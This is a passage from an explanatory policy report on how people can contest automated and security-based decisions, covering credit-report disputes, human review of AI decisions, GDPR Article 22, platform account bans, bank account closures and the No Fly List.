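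The letter also suggests that "the furnisher's answer" may depend on who gives it. The person who knew the account agreed with Sheppard, but the bureaus kept reporting that they had verified the debt. Presumably a different department, or software, was answering the disputes from a record that nobody had corrected. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the company that supplied the information. That is sensible, but it works only if the company's staff also correct the record it uses to answer the bureau.

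### The bureaus' defence

The bureaus argue that most disputes don't need a detailed investigation. TransUnion told the agencies in 2006 that most of the disputes it received came with no specific information or documents, and 22% of disputes reached the bureaus by phone. If a customer says that her balance is out of date, a quick automated check against the lender's records is the right response. This is a good argument for automating routine cases, but it doesn't excuse leaving documents unread when people do send them.

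They also say that credit-repair firms swamp them with baseless disputes. These firms charge customers to challenge negative entries, including true ones, in the hope that a furnisher will miss the deadline. The problem is real, and *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers when complaints to the agency doubled in a year to 6.6 million. But the CFPB and a House subcommittee have also found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and caught legitimate complaints, apparently including Sheppard's postcard.

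Fear of abuse has made the bureaus secretive. In 2006 their trade association would not let the agencies print the list of 26 dispute codes, because it thought credit-repair firms would exploit it. Equifax may have kept its criteria for proof unpublished for a similar reason. This secrecy probably hurts honest people like Ruth, who files one dispute, more than the firms, which can file thousands and learn by trial and error what works.

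In 2006, the card company Visa raised the broader objection that reporting to a credit bureau is voluntary, so some lenders might stop if disputes became too expensive. Other lenders would then know less about their applicants and might charge everyone more. That risk limits how much work a law can demand for each dispute. The objection is less persuasive against asking a collector for the document that shows who borrowed the money, since a collector without it arguably shouldn't be reporting the debt.

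### What counts as a reasonable investigation

The bureaus' remaining argument is that they are not courts, and judges largely agree. Sarvadi (2026), writing from the industry's side in *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication*, says the central question in these lawsuits is whether a reasonable investigation could have uncovered the error. In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank* (2025), an appeals court ruled for the bank because no reasonable investigation would have led to a different result. A person can therefore lose even after a careless investigation, if a careful one would also have missed the error.

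Several appeals courts add that the error must be "objectively and readily verifiable". The amount of a debt and the date someone opened an account meet this test, and a mix-up over Social Security numbers may too. Disputes that depend on who is telling the truth, or on an unsettled point of law, fail it. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025), the court held that bureaus need not investigate whether a debt is legally valid. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), another court said it would be unreasonable to require investigations that resemble full court proceedings. Furnishers sometimes have to do more than bureaus, because they hold the account and know the customer. In *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), the court accepted that furnishers may have to apply the law to the facts where this is straightforward.

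Ruth's dispute should pass this test easily, because the collector can compare her Social Security number and date of birth with the borrower's. Sheppard's probably passes too, given the account manager's letter. Her dispute would have had a harder time passing if she had signed for the loan and then argued that her divorce settlement made her ex-husband responsible for it.

A 2026 ruling, *Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage*, makes the crude dispute codes more important. The court held that a firm has to investigate only what it learned about the dispute from the description it received, so a vague description may justify a more limited investigation. If a bureau reduces Ruth's careful letter to a generic code and doesn't forward the letter itself, the collector can do less, and the bureau will rely on whatever the collector did. Ruth may therefore get a limited investigation even though she described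 her problem fully.

### What an AI investigator could fix

A capable AI system could remove the shortage of attention. If it could read the whole file on a disputed item for 20 cents, reviewing all 38 million of TransUnion's items would cost $7.6 million a year. Paying people $20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each item would cost about $127 million. These prices are invented, but the gap is so large that the exact figures hardly matter.

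The system could turn Ruth's explanation into a precise question for the collector, such as whether the borrower's date of birth matches hers. It could read every upload, including letters that show only half an account number, and tell her at once if something was missing. It could also recognise the same debt under a new collector's name, write a letter showing the entry before and after, and check a disputed bankruptcy against court records. Equifax's staff rules did not provide for consulting the federal courts' cheap online records when a person's documents contradicted its contractor.

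Several of these repairs don't require AI. The CFPB ordered Equifax to show people every dispute description, give examples of acceptable proof and review earlier disputes before calling a new one frivolous. Equifax must also flag illogical answers from furnishers and track how often each furnisher gives them, how often it confirms disputed data, and how often people dispute the same item again. It must identify furnishers whose failings are so persistent that their data should be removed from people's files. The order gave Equifax until about May 2026 to open the new online portal.

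AI could perhaps add the most by tracking furnishers. A bureau learns little when a collector confirms that one debt is accurate, but an AI system that read every file could notice that the collector had confirmed 400 debts in a month and that in 90 of those cases the person had sent strong evidence of mistaken identity. Even a good human investigator who saw ten of these files would probably miss the pattern.

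### When the furnisher still decides

Suppose the bureau spends 20 cents to have the AI investigator read Ruth's file, and the investigator concludes that the debt almost certainly belongs to her namesake. It sends the evidence to the collector, and the collector replies "accurate". If the bureau's software still follows the collector's answer, the debt stays on her report despite the investigator's finding.

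The statute requires the bureau to conduct a reasonable investigation of its own and delete what it can't verify, so this deference isn't required. In 2006, consumer groups proposed that furnishers should have to supply the underlying documents, such as a signed application when someone alleges forgery, and that the bureau should then reach its own conclusion. A bureau with an AI investigator could apply this rule selectively. In routine cases, it would accept a reply of "accurate" without documents. If the investigator found a specific conflict, such as two different dates of birth, the furnisher would have to send a record that resolved it, or the bureau would delete the entry.

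Some genuine debts would disappear under such a rule, because old paperwork gets lost, especially when collectors resell debts. Credit-repair firms would try to manufacture conflicts. Letters are now easy to forge, and a letterhead is almost no evidence that a letter is real, so the investigator would have to confirm important documents with whoever issued them. These drawbacks are real, but at present Ruth bears the consequences of the collector's missing paperwork, and she had no part in creating or keeping it.

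Other errors would remain even under a better rule, because a bureau's investigator sees only what people and furnishers send the bureau. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes the CFPB's findings against American Honda Finance, which let customers defer car payments during the pandemic and promised to keep reporting their accounts as current. The company then reported customers as delinquent for not paying during the deferral. Its payment records would have confirmed that they had not paid. An investigator could have found the error only by reading the promise, and a customer might not have kept a copy.

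The hardest cases concern facts that no document contains. In December 2024, the CFPB asked whether debts that people are coerced into, often by an abusive partner, should count as identity theft. In such cases the signature is genuine and every record matches. An AI system could summarise the consumer's account and look for signs that support it, but somebody would still have to decide whether to believe it. Under the courts' current test, that decision falls outside a bureau's duty to investigate.

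The test could shift as the technology improves, since what a firm can "readily" verify depends on the time and money it takes. In 2021 a bureau could plausibly have argued that it lacked the staff to read every letter, but that argument would be much harder to make if its software could read them all for a few cents each.

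## Making human review real

The lender already has Ruth's payslip when she asks for a person to look at her refusal. A loan officer opens the case and sees a score of 140, a pass mark of 180 and a button labelled "confirm". If the officer presses it after half a minute, Ruth has had a human review that did nothing to help her.

### What the reviewer needs

The officer needs the authority to approve the loan herself. If she can only send a comment to a department that follows the score, her opinion will have as little effect as the finding of a bureau investigator whom the collector can overrule with a two-digit code. It would also help if she had options besides full approval and refusal, such as offering Ruth half the loan now, or all of it once the next statement shows a lower balance.

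The reviewer also needs time. Suppose the lender gets 400 appeals a week, and two officers can each spend 30 hours on them. To get through all 400, they can spend only nine minutes on each. If it takes 20 minutes to check a payslip against card statements and run the score again, they can properly examine only 180.

The payslip matters because it is information the scorecard lacked. An officer who sees only the five figures the scorecard used will probably reach the same answer, and if she reaches a different one, she may have no good reason for it.

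Finally, the reviewing officer must be able to disagree with the software without being penalized. If her manager counts the loans she approved on appeal that later went bad, but nobody counts the good customers she turned away because they never got a loan to repay, her safest policy is to confirm every refusal. The manager could reduce this pressure by having a second officer re-examine a random sample of the refusals she confirms as well as those she reverses.

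### How people treat automated advice

Even experts often follow bad advice from software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

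Language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave each doctor six cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice on every case, while the other got advice with planted errors on three. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its output. Training alone is therefore unlikely to stop reviewers on an appeals desk from accepting an AI's mistakes.

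People also override good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant facts it lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative ones. This supports giving Ruth's officer the payslip, and is a reason not to give the officer discretion alone.

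The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

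Adding a person does not reliably improve an AI's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

None of these experiments tested an appeal, in which the reviewer knows that somebody objects and may have sent new evidence. That ought to make her more sceptical of the software. But if most appeals she sees are baseless, she could learn to ignore them.

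A firm can reduce deference by changing what the reviewer sees first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it, or had to wait or ask for it. Participants liked these designs least. Ruth's officer could read the payslip and write down a provisional answer before seeing the score, which would take perhaps a minute per case.

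### The right to a human reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

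Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so firms are tempted to put an employee at the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. Two European rulings have made that argument harder to sustain.

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) arose after a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost every instance when the score was poor. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still covers a score when a loan officer reviews it but nearly always follows it.

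Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of the automated decisions. In a companion case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. A firm that relies on human review should therefore be able to prove that the review is real, for instance with records of what each reviewer read, how long the review took and how often reviewers reversed the software's decisions.

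Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the package would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its own around February 2027. The current text applies until Parliament and the member states agree.

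The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets firms make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involved no "meaningful" human involvement, so just pressing "confirm" should not count. But the British approach relies much more on appeals, because a human usually gets involved only after the software has decided.

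American rights to human review are newer and depend on the state. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would let people appeal harmful decisions in areas such as lending and employment, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating replacements, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on the Act.

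California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that will generally require businesses to let people opt out of automated systems used for significant decisions. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to change the decision. But the rules set no minimum time for a review and do not protect a reviewer who often disagrees with the software. They will also not cover many bank loans, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

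### Appeals at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given many people reason to doubt that anyone reads their appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another.

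In September 2026, Meta shut down the Facebook profile that Jasmine Ault of Toronto had kept for 20 years, along with her Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on Canadian press reports, says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, and only chatbots answered her.

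The errors can do serious damage. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. According to Constantin, she sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

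When Meta announced more AI enforcement in March 2026, it said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) went further and said that expert teams make the final decision on these appeals. Constantin, however, reports that Meta was giving AI more power over appeals and later laid off people who handled them.

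The published facts don't show which description is right. A person may have looked at Ault's appeal, but could hardly have considered 20 years of posts in a few minutes. A firm could largely end this argument by telling each user whether a person made the decision and what that person examined.

Meta also says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It says its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if this is right, it does not answer Hanson's complaint. If human staff wrongly banned 1,000 people, tools that made 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly ban 870, and each of them would need a working appeal.

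### What the Oversight Board said

In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. Meta chose the case, and its facts were much less sympathetic than Hanson's. The user had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it to more than 70,000 followers. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed that Meta was right to ban him but said this was not a blanket endorsement of how Meta bans people.

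More than 750 people had sent in eligible comments, mostly about their own bans. Many said they never got an explanation or couldn't appeal, and some said Meta rejected appeals within moments. These people chose to write, and some presumably deserved their bans, so the comments don't show how common wrongful bans are.

The Board's main principle on appeals, which does not depend on those numbers, is that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. The Board wanted users to be able to give written reasons, and suggested labels such as "it's satire" to show which exception they are claiming. It welcomed better AI for reviews, but wanted companies to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where one violation is enough for a permanent ban.

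The Board also criticised the lack of penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta had restricted this user's account ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking the rules. A reviewer with doubts about a ban must therefore either restore the account in full or leave it closed for good, and she may well leave it closed if the accusation is serious. Letting the user read but not post for a month would give her a safer option.

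Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, and it still cannot hear appeals from people like Hanson or Ault.

### The developer who went viral

On 28 November 2026, a software developer named Noah Dunnagan posted on X that Google had disabled his account. Millions of people saw the post, and a Google DeepMind employee promised in public to fix the problem. Dunnagan had the account back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had produced a false positive. Google compared those systems to a bank's fraud monitoring.

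Google's review clearly worked once someone with authority looked at the case. Sharma notes that most people in that position have only the appeal form. The journalist in the Meta case had a similar advantage, since Meta acted on the threats against her only after she complained to employees she knew. A company that corrects such cases quickly when they become public has the staff and authority to correct others, so the ordinary appeal probably lacks a way to reach those staff.

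Google also promised to let more users restore their own accounts by confirming a text message. This should help when an account has been hijacked, for the same reason that it helps with Ruth's card. It is less useful against other accusations. For example, Google told Dunnagan that a bot might have created the account, according to *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* (Ammon News, reprinted from TechRadar). Confirming a text message is weaker evidence against that accusation, because someone who runs many fake accounts can buy phone numbers for them.

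A second developer, Ed Andersen, complained that same weekend that a frozen Google Payments account had also stopped his advertising income and his earnings from YouTube. He argued that Google should block only the service with the problem. That would also make review easier, because taking longer to review a blocked payment does less harm if the customer still has his email.

### The case for a second AI

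A second AI system might do this work better than a person with nine minutes. It could read the whole file and every attachment, apply the same standard to the first and last appeals of the day, and would face no pressure from a manager. Some evidence suggests that a person adds less than one would hope. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it, and current models are far stronger.

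An appeals reviewer sees an unusual set of cases, which includes the first system's mistakes. Suppose the first AI wrongly bans 100 people, and a second AI would wrongly ban only 5% of honest users in general. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the second will uphold about five of the 100 bans. If both learned from similar data and react to the same misleading signs, it might uphold 60, even though its error rate for honest users in general is still 5%.

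AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. So buying an AI reviewer from another supplier doesn't make it independent. New evidence, such as a payslip or a login record, probably matters more, because it can change the answer of a system that would otherwise repeat the mistake.

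An AI reviewer that can restore accounts is also a target for fraudsters. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A fraudster who finds wording that works on an AI reviewer can reuse it thousands of times, while a trick that fools one loan officer may fail with the next.

A sensible division of work would let the second AI grant clear appeals but leave every refusal to a person. If it granted the clearest 220 of the lender's 400 weekly appeals, the officers would have 20 minutes for each of the other 180. This also fits the law better, because Article 22 and its British replacement entitle people to human intervention, which a second AI can't provide. The firm would have to cap what the AI may restore and check a sample of its approvals for fraud.

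### A test that could settle it

A firm could find out which reviewer is better by using old cases in which the truth has since come out. Login records may have shown who controlled a hijacked account, for example, or the original contract may have turned up in a dispute over a debt. The comparison would go like this:

1. The firm collects contested cases, including justified restrictions and dishonest appeals, and removes the original outcome and everything learned later.
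2. Human reviewers and the second AI judge the same cases separately.
3. Each judges some cases on the original file alone and others with the person's new evidence.
4. Some of the human reviewers get their usual few minutes, and others get 20.
5. Someone outside the appeals team compares the answers with the truth, without knowing who gave them.

The third and fourth steps keep the comparison fair. If an AI with new evidence does better than a hurried person without it, the evidence may explain the entire difference.

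The firm should report both how often reviewers uphold wrongful restrictions and how often they lift justified ones, because a reviewer can correct more wrongful restrictions simply by granting more appeals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 restrictions were wrong. Human reviewers correct 225 of them and mistakenly lift 35 justified ones, while the AI corrects 255 and mistakenly lifts 84. The AI helps 30 more honest people but lets in 49 more dishonest ones. That may be a good trade for accounts that hold family photographs, but it is a bad one if the 49 include people who post death threats.

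Small tests won't be enough. To tell a reviewer that corrects 80% of wrongful restrictions from one that corrects 75%, a firm would need to test each on about 1,100 wrongful restrictions if they judged different cases, though usually fewer if they judged the same ones. Large platforms should easily find that many. Meta already compares its enforcement AI with its most experienced reviewers before using it, but agreement with those reviewers is a weaker standard than correctness, because the AI would get credit for repeating their mistakes.

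## When reasons are withheld for security

Suppose Ruth collects money from her cousins for a funeral overseas and forwards it the next day, and her bank freezes her account. When she calls, the clerk tells her only that the account is under review. She could explain the payments in two minutes if somebody asked. But the bank suspects money laundering, and telling her so may be illegal.

Explaining a restriction would help an honest customer clear up the mistake, but it would also help a launderer avoid detection next time. This is a more serious worry than the gaming of credit scores, because a launderer who learns what the bank noticed only becomes harder to catch, and he can tell others. AI companies have the same worry about explaining their misuse filters.

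### Frozen and closed accounts

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and the law limits what they can tell the customer. In the UK, bank staff commit an offence called tipping off if they disclose such a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. These bans exist because a suspect who learned of a report could move the money or destroy records before the police acted. The bans cover the report itself, and a bank may have other reasons for a freeze that it could lawfully give. But it can seldom explain a freeze that followed a report without hinting at the report, so it is safest for staff to say nothing.

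*Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, describes two customers whose banks blocked or closed accounts without giving reasons. Atilio Andrade ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia, Spain, until his bank blocked his accounts. He moved to a second bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had mistakenly labelled his transfers as currency exchange, which banks treat as high-risk. Koffi Agodjro, an imam, was serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed its account.

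The reporters tried to find out whether software had caused the closures. Andrade's first bank denied using AI for this. It changed its explanation after the reporters obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect suspicious operations. The bank then said that algorithms played a part but a person always made the final decision. AlgorithmWatch could not confirm that an algorithm caused either man's closure. It calls such errors very common, but two cases are too few to show how common they are.

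The compliance chief of La Banque Postale, a French bank, told AlgorithmWatch that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone assess these alerts. But a bank risks an enormous fine for missing a launderer and only a complaint for dropping an honest customer. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said that investigators err on the safe side because they don't want to be blamed later.

The second bank could have corrected its mistake by asking Andrade what his business did. Banks routinely ask customers this, so the question would have revealed nothing. Instead, he fought for two years. According to Gherson's *AI and de-banking* (2026), some UK customers learn what a bank holds against them only by demanding a copy of their personal data. Gherson is a law firm that sells help with such requests.

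### The UK's rules on closing accounts

UK banks have had to explain more account closures since 28 April 2026. HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The notice must also tell customers how to complain to the bank and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between financial firms and their customers. The earlier payment rules did not require banks to explain closures, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025).

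The new rules cover only contracts made on or after that date. Someone who opened an account in 2015 generally still gets two months' notice and no right to reasons. The rules also apply only to closures, so they don't help a customer whose bank freezes the account without closing it.

The exceptions exclude many of the people who most need an explanation:

| Situation | Notice period | Reasons |
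|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closure | 90 days | Required |
| The customer abuses staff, or gave false information without which the bank would have refused the account | None, but the bank must write without delay | Required |
| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime | None | Not required |
| The bank cannot complete its money-laundering checks on the customer | None | Not required |
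| Immigration law, a regulator or a minister requires the closure | None | Not required |
| The bank reasonably believes that the customer's trade probably involves an offence and has used the account for it | None | Not required |

If the notice rules conflict with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, the other duty prevails.

Serious crime includes money laundering, so a bank that suspected Ruth of it could close her account without telling her why. An earlier draft required the bank to have a reasonable belief that a crime was involved. HM Treasury lowered the standard to reasonable grounds for suspicion after trade associations and firms objected that belief was too hard to establish and inconsistent with other financial-crime law. The objection makes sense, since a bank must report a suspicion long before it could prove anything. But the lower standard also means that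 more innocent people lose their right to reasons. If, for example, suspicion becomes reasonable at a one-in-five chance of crime, four out of five customers at that threshold have done nothing wrong.

The rules may also make a bank's silence more informative. When banks explained few closures, a customer who got no reasons could not infer much. Once most customers get 90 days' notice and an explanation, someone who gets neither can guess that the bank suspects a crime. This weakens the case for withholding every detail after a closure, because what remains secret is mainly what the bank noticed and whom it told. The case for silence is unchanged while the account is open and the police are watching it.

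HM Treasury expects the changes to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years, or less than £8 million a year across the whole industry, so firms can evidently afford to explain ordinary closures.

Official complaint figures don't show how often banks close the wrong accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* counts 32,900 complaints about current accounts in the year to March 2026, down from 36,200 a year earlier, and 8,900 about electronic money. These complaints cover every kind of problem, from fees to fraud. In the last quarter of 2025, the Service upheld 27% of complaints about all products, or 31% excluding a large group of car-finance cases. A separate figure for unexplained closures would be far more useful.

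### The No Fly List

US courts have considered how much the government must tell people when it restricts them for security reasons. The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the US. It is part of a larger terrorist watchlist kept by an FBI-run centre. The centre can put someone on the No Fly List if it has a "reasonable suspicion" that the person poses a threat of terrorism.

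US law requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to offer a "timely and fair process" to travellers it has wrongly identified as threats. DHS launched its redress programme in February 2007. For years, travellers who complained got a letter saying that the review was complete, but not whether they were on the watchlist or could fly. The government fears that disclosing someone's status could expose its sources and methods and let a suspect change behaviour or destroy evidence, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

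Ten people sued in 2010 after they could not board their flights, and others joined them. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that the redress process for the No Fly List violated their right to due process. The ACLU, which represented them, reports in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that in October of that year the government told seven of the 13 plaintiffs they were not on the list and gave summaries of its reasons to the other six.

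The government revised the process in 2015. For a US citizen or permanent resident on the list whom an airline has turned away, it now works like this:

1. DHS confirms that the traveller is on the list.
2. If the traveller asks for more, a second letter names the criterion they met and, where security permits, summarises the evidence.
3. The traveller sends a reply and any evidence, and the FBI's centre makes a recommendation.
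4. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides, giving reasons as far as security permits.
5. The traveller can take the decision to a federal appeals court.

Four of the plaintiffs, all US citizens, remained on the list and argued that this was still unfair. The letters they received varied widely in detail. One man's letter described what he had allegedly told FBI agents in an interview, including that he had emailed a terrorist cleric. Another man learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. He could offer proof of whom he had visited, but he could not know whether that was what worried the government.

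Under Judge Fisher's opinion in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), people on the No Fly List are presumptively entitled to all the reasons for their listing and to the original evidence, including evidence in their favour. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified, it truly affects national security, and no reasonable measure could reduce the unfairness. Such a measure might be an unclassified summary, or letting a lawyer with security clearance read the file. A court should make the government explain what it withheld and why nothing less drastic would do, and should examine the explanation critically.

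The government still won. The judges read the secret filings and concluded that the government could not safely have summarised the missing reasons. Nothing in the record showed that any plaintiff had a lawyer with security clearance, and the judges didn't think the extra reasons would have changed the outcome. They also accepted reasonable suspicion as the standard, although the plaintiffs pointed out that it lets the government list someone it thinks is probably harmless. The judges acknowledged that nobody had cited a case in which such a low standard justified such a serious and indefinite restriction, but they relied on Congress's instruction to the TSA to identify people who "may be" a threat. The ACLU says that by then the four men had been unable to fly for more than nine years and had never been charged with a crime.

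The ruling is demanding in principle, but it changed little for these plaintiffs because the only people outside the government who saw the secret material were those who judged whether secrecy was needed.

Outcomes since then suggest that asking for a review is worthwhile. GAO examined about 20,000 inquiries that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made to DHS between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. Of those, 21 came from people whom officials had confused with someone on it. The other 268 people were on the watchlist, and the review removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive part, a total of 36% of those listed.

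Neither a removal nor an unchanged listing proves whether the original listing was right. A removal, for example, may reflect facts that came to light later. The detailed process for people on the No Fly List is hard to judge because only nine people asked for more information in that period. One moved to a less restrictive list, and eight were still waiting when the period ended.

### Two matching names

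Some errors don't involve secret evidence. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer checked his credit through TransUnion, whose report marked his name as a "potential match" to a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell him the car.

The Supreme Court recounted in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that TransUnion's software compared only first and last names and produced many false positives. The Treasury list is public and often gives dates of birth, so TransUnion could have ruled out most of these false positives without any secret information. Suppose 200 innocent Americans share a name with one person on the list, and their dates of birth are spread over 55 years, or about 20,000 days. Comparing names alone flags all 200. Comparing dates of birth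 as well flags an innocent person in only about one such group in a hundred.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), a jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four, holding that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people to other businesses, and those people could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough.

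Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it common sense that a letter calling someone a potential terrorist does harm. The later settlement followed the majority opinion and, according to the debt collectors' trade association ACA International, covered only people whose alerts had reached a third party.

*Standing and Privacy Harms*, a legal critique, argues that the ruling almost eliminates private lawsuits as a way to enforce many privacy laws. That may be too strong, since people can still sue if a false alert about them reaches a lender or a shop. But a bureau now risks much less by keeping false alerts in its files, and the people affected may not discover them until they try to buy a car.

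### Remedies that keep the secret

A firm or agency can do a good deal for an honest person without revealing what its software looks for. Each of these remedies has a price:

| Remedy | What an honest person gains | Cost to security | What remains unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Quick release if the flag concerns a namesake | Almost none | No help if the flag concerns the right person |
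| General category of reason | A hint about which papers to send | Small if the category is broad | May be too vague to answer |
| Summary of the allegation | A chance to reply to specific claims | High if it points to an informant or a method | The accuser decides what to leave out |
| Cleared lawyer or independent examiner | An outsider tests the whole file | More people know the secret | The person can't correct facts they never hear |
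| Time limit | An end to indefinite suspicion | May cut short a real investigation | A busy official may simply renew the restriction |
| Compensation | Money for losses | No details revealed, but payment shows that suspicion has lifted | Arrives late, and only if someone finds the error |

The firm should always check the person's identity first and record the result, so that the person doesn't have to prove it again every month. When DHS finds that it has confused a traveller with someone on the watchlist, the TSA adds the traveller to a "Cleared List". DHS may also issue a seven-digit number that the traveller enters when buying tickets.

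How much a category helps depends on how the firm defines it. All four criteria for the No Fly List describe threats of terrorism, so naming one tells a traveller little they could not have guessed. If a bank told Ruth it had questions about "recent transfers abroad", that would prompt her to send the funeral director's invoice. A launderer would also learn something, although he already knows the bank has frozen his account and what he used it for. The larger risk is that criminals compare many such letters, which is a reason to keep the categories few and broad.

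The risk of giving someone a summary of the evidence against them depends on where the evidence came from. The man who had talked to the FBI learned little about its methods from reading an account of his own interview. If the allegation had come from an informant, even a short summary might have identified the source. Ruth already knows every payment she made, so a list of the payments in question exposes no informant, though it shows her which ones the bank noticed.

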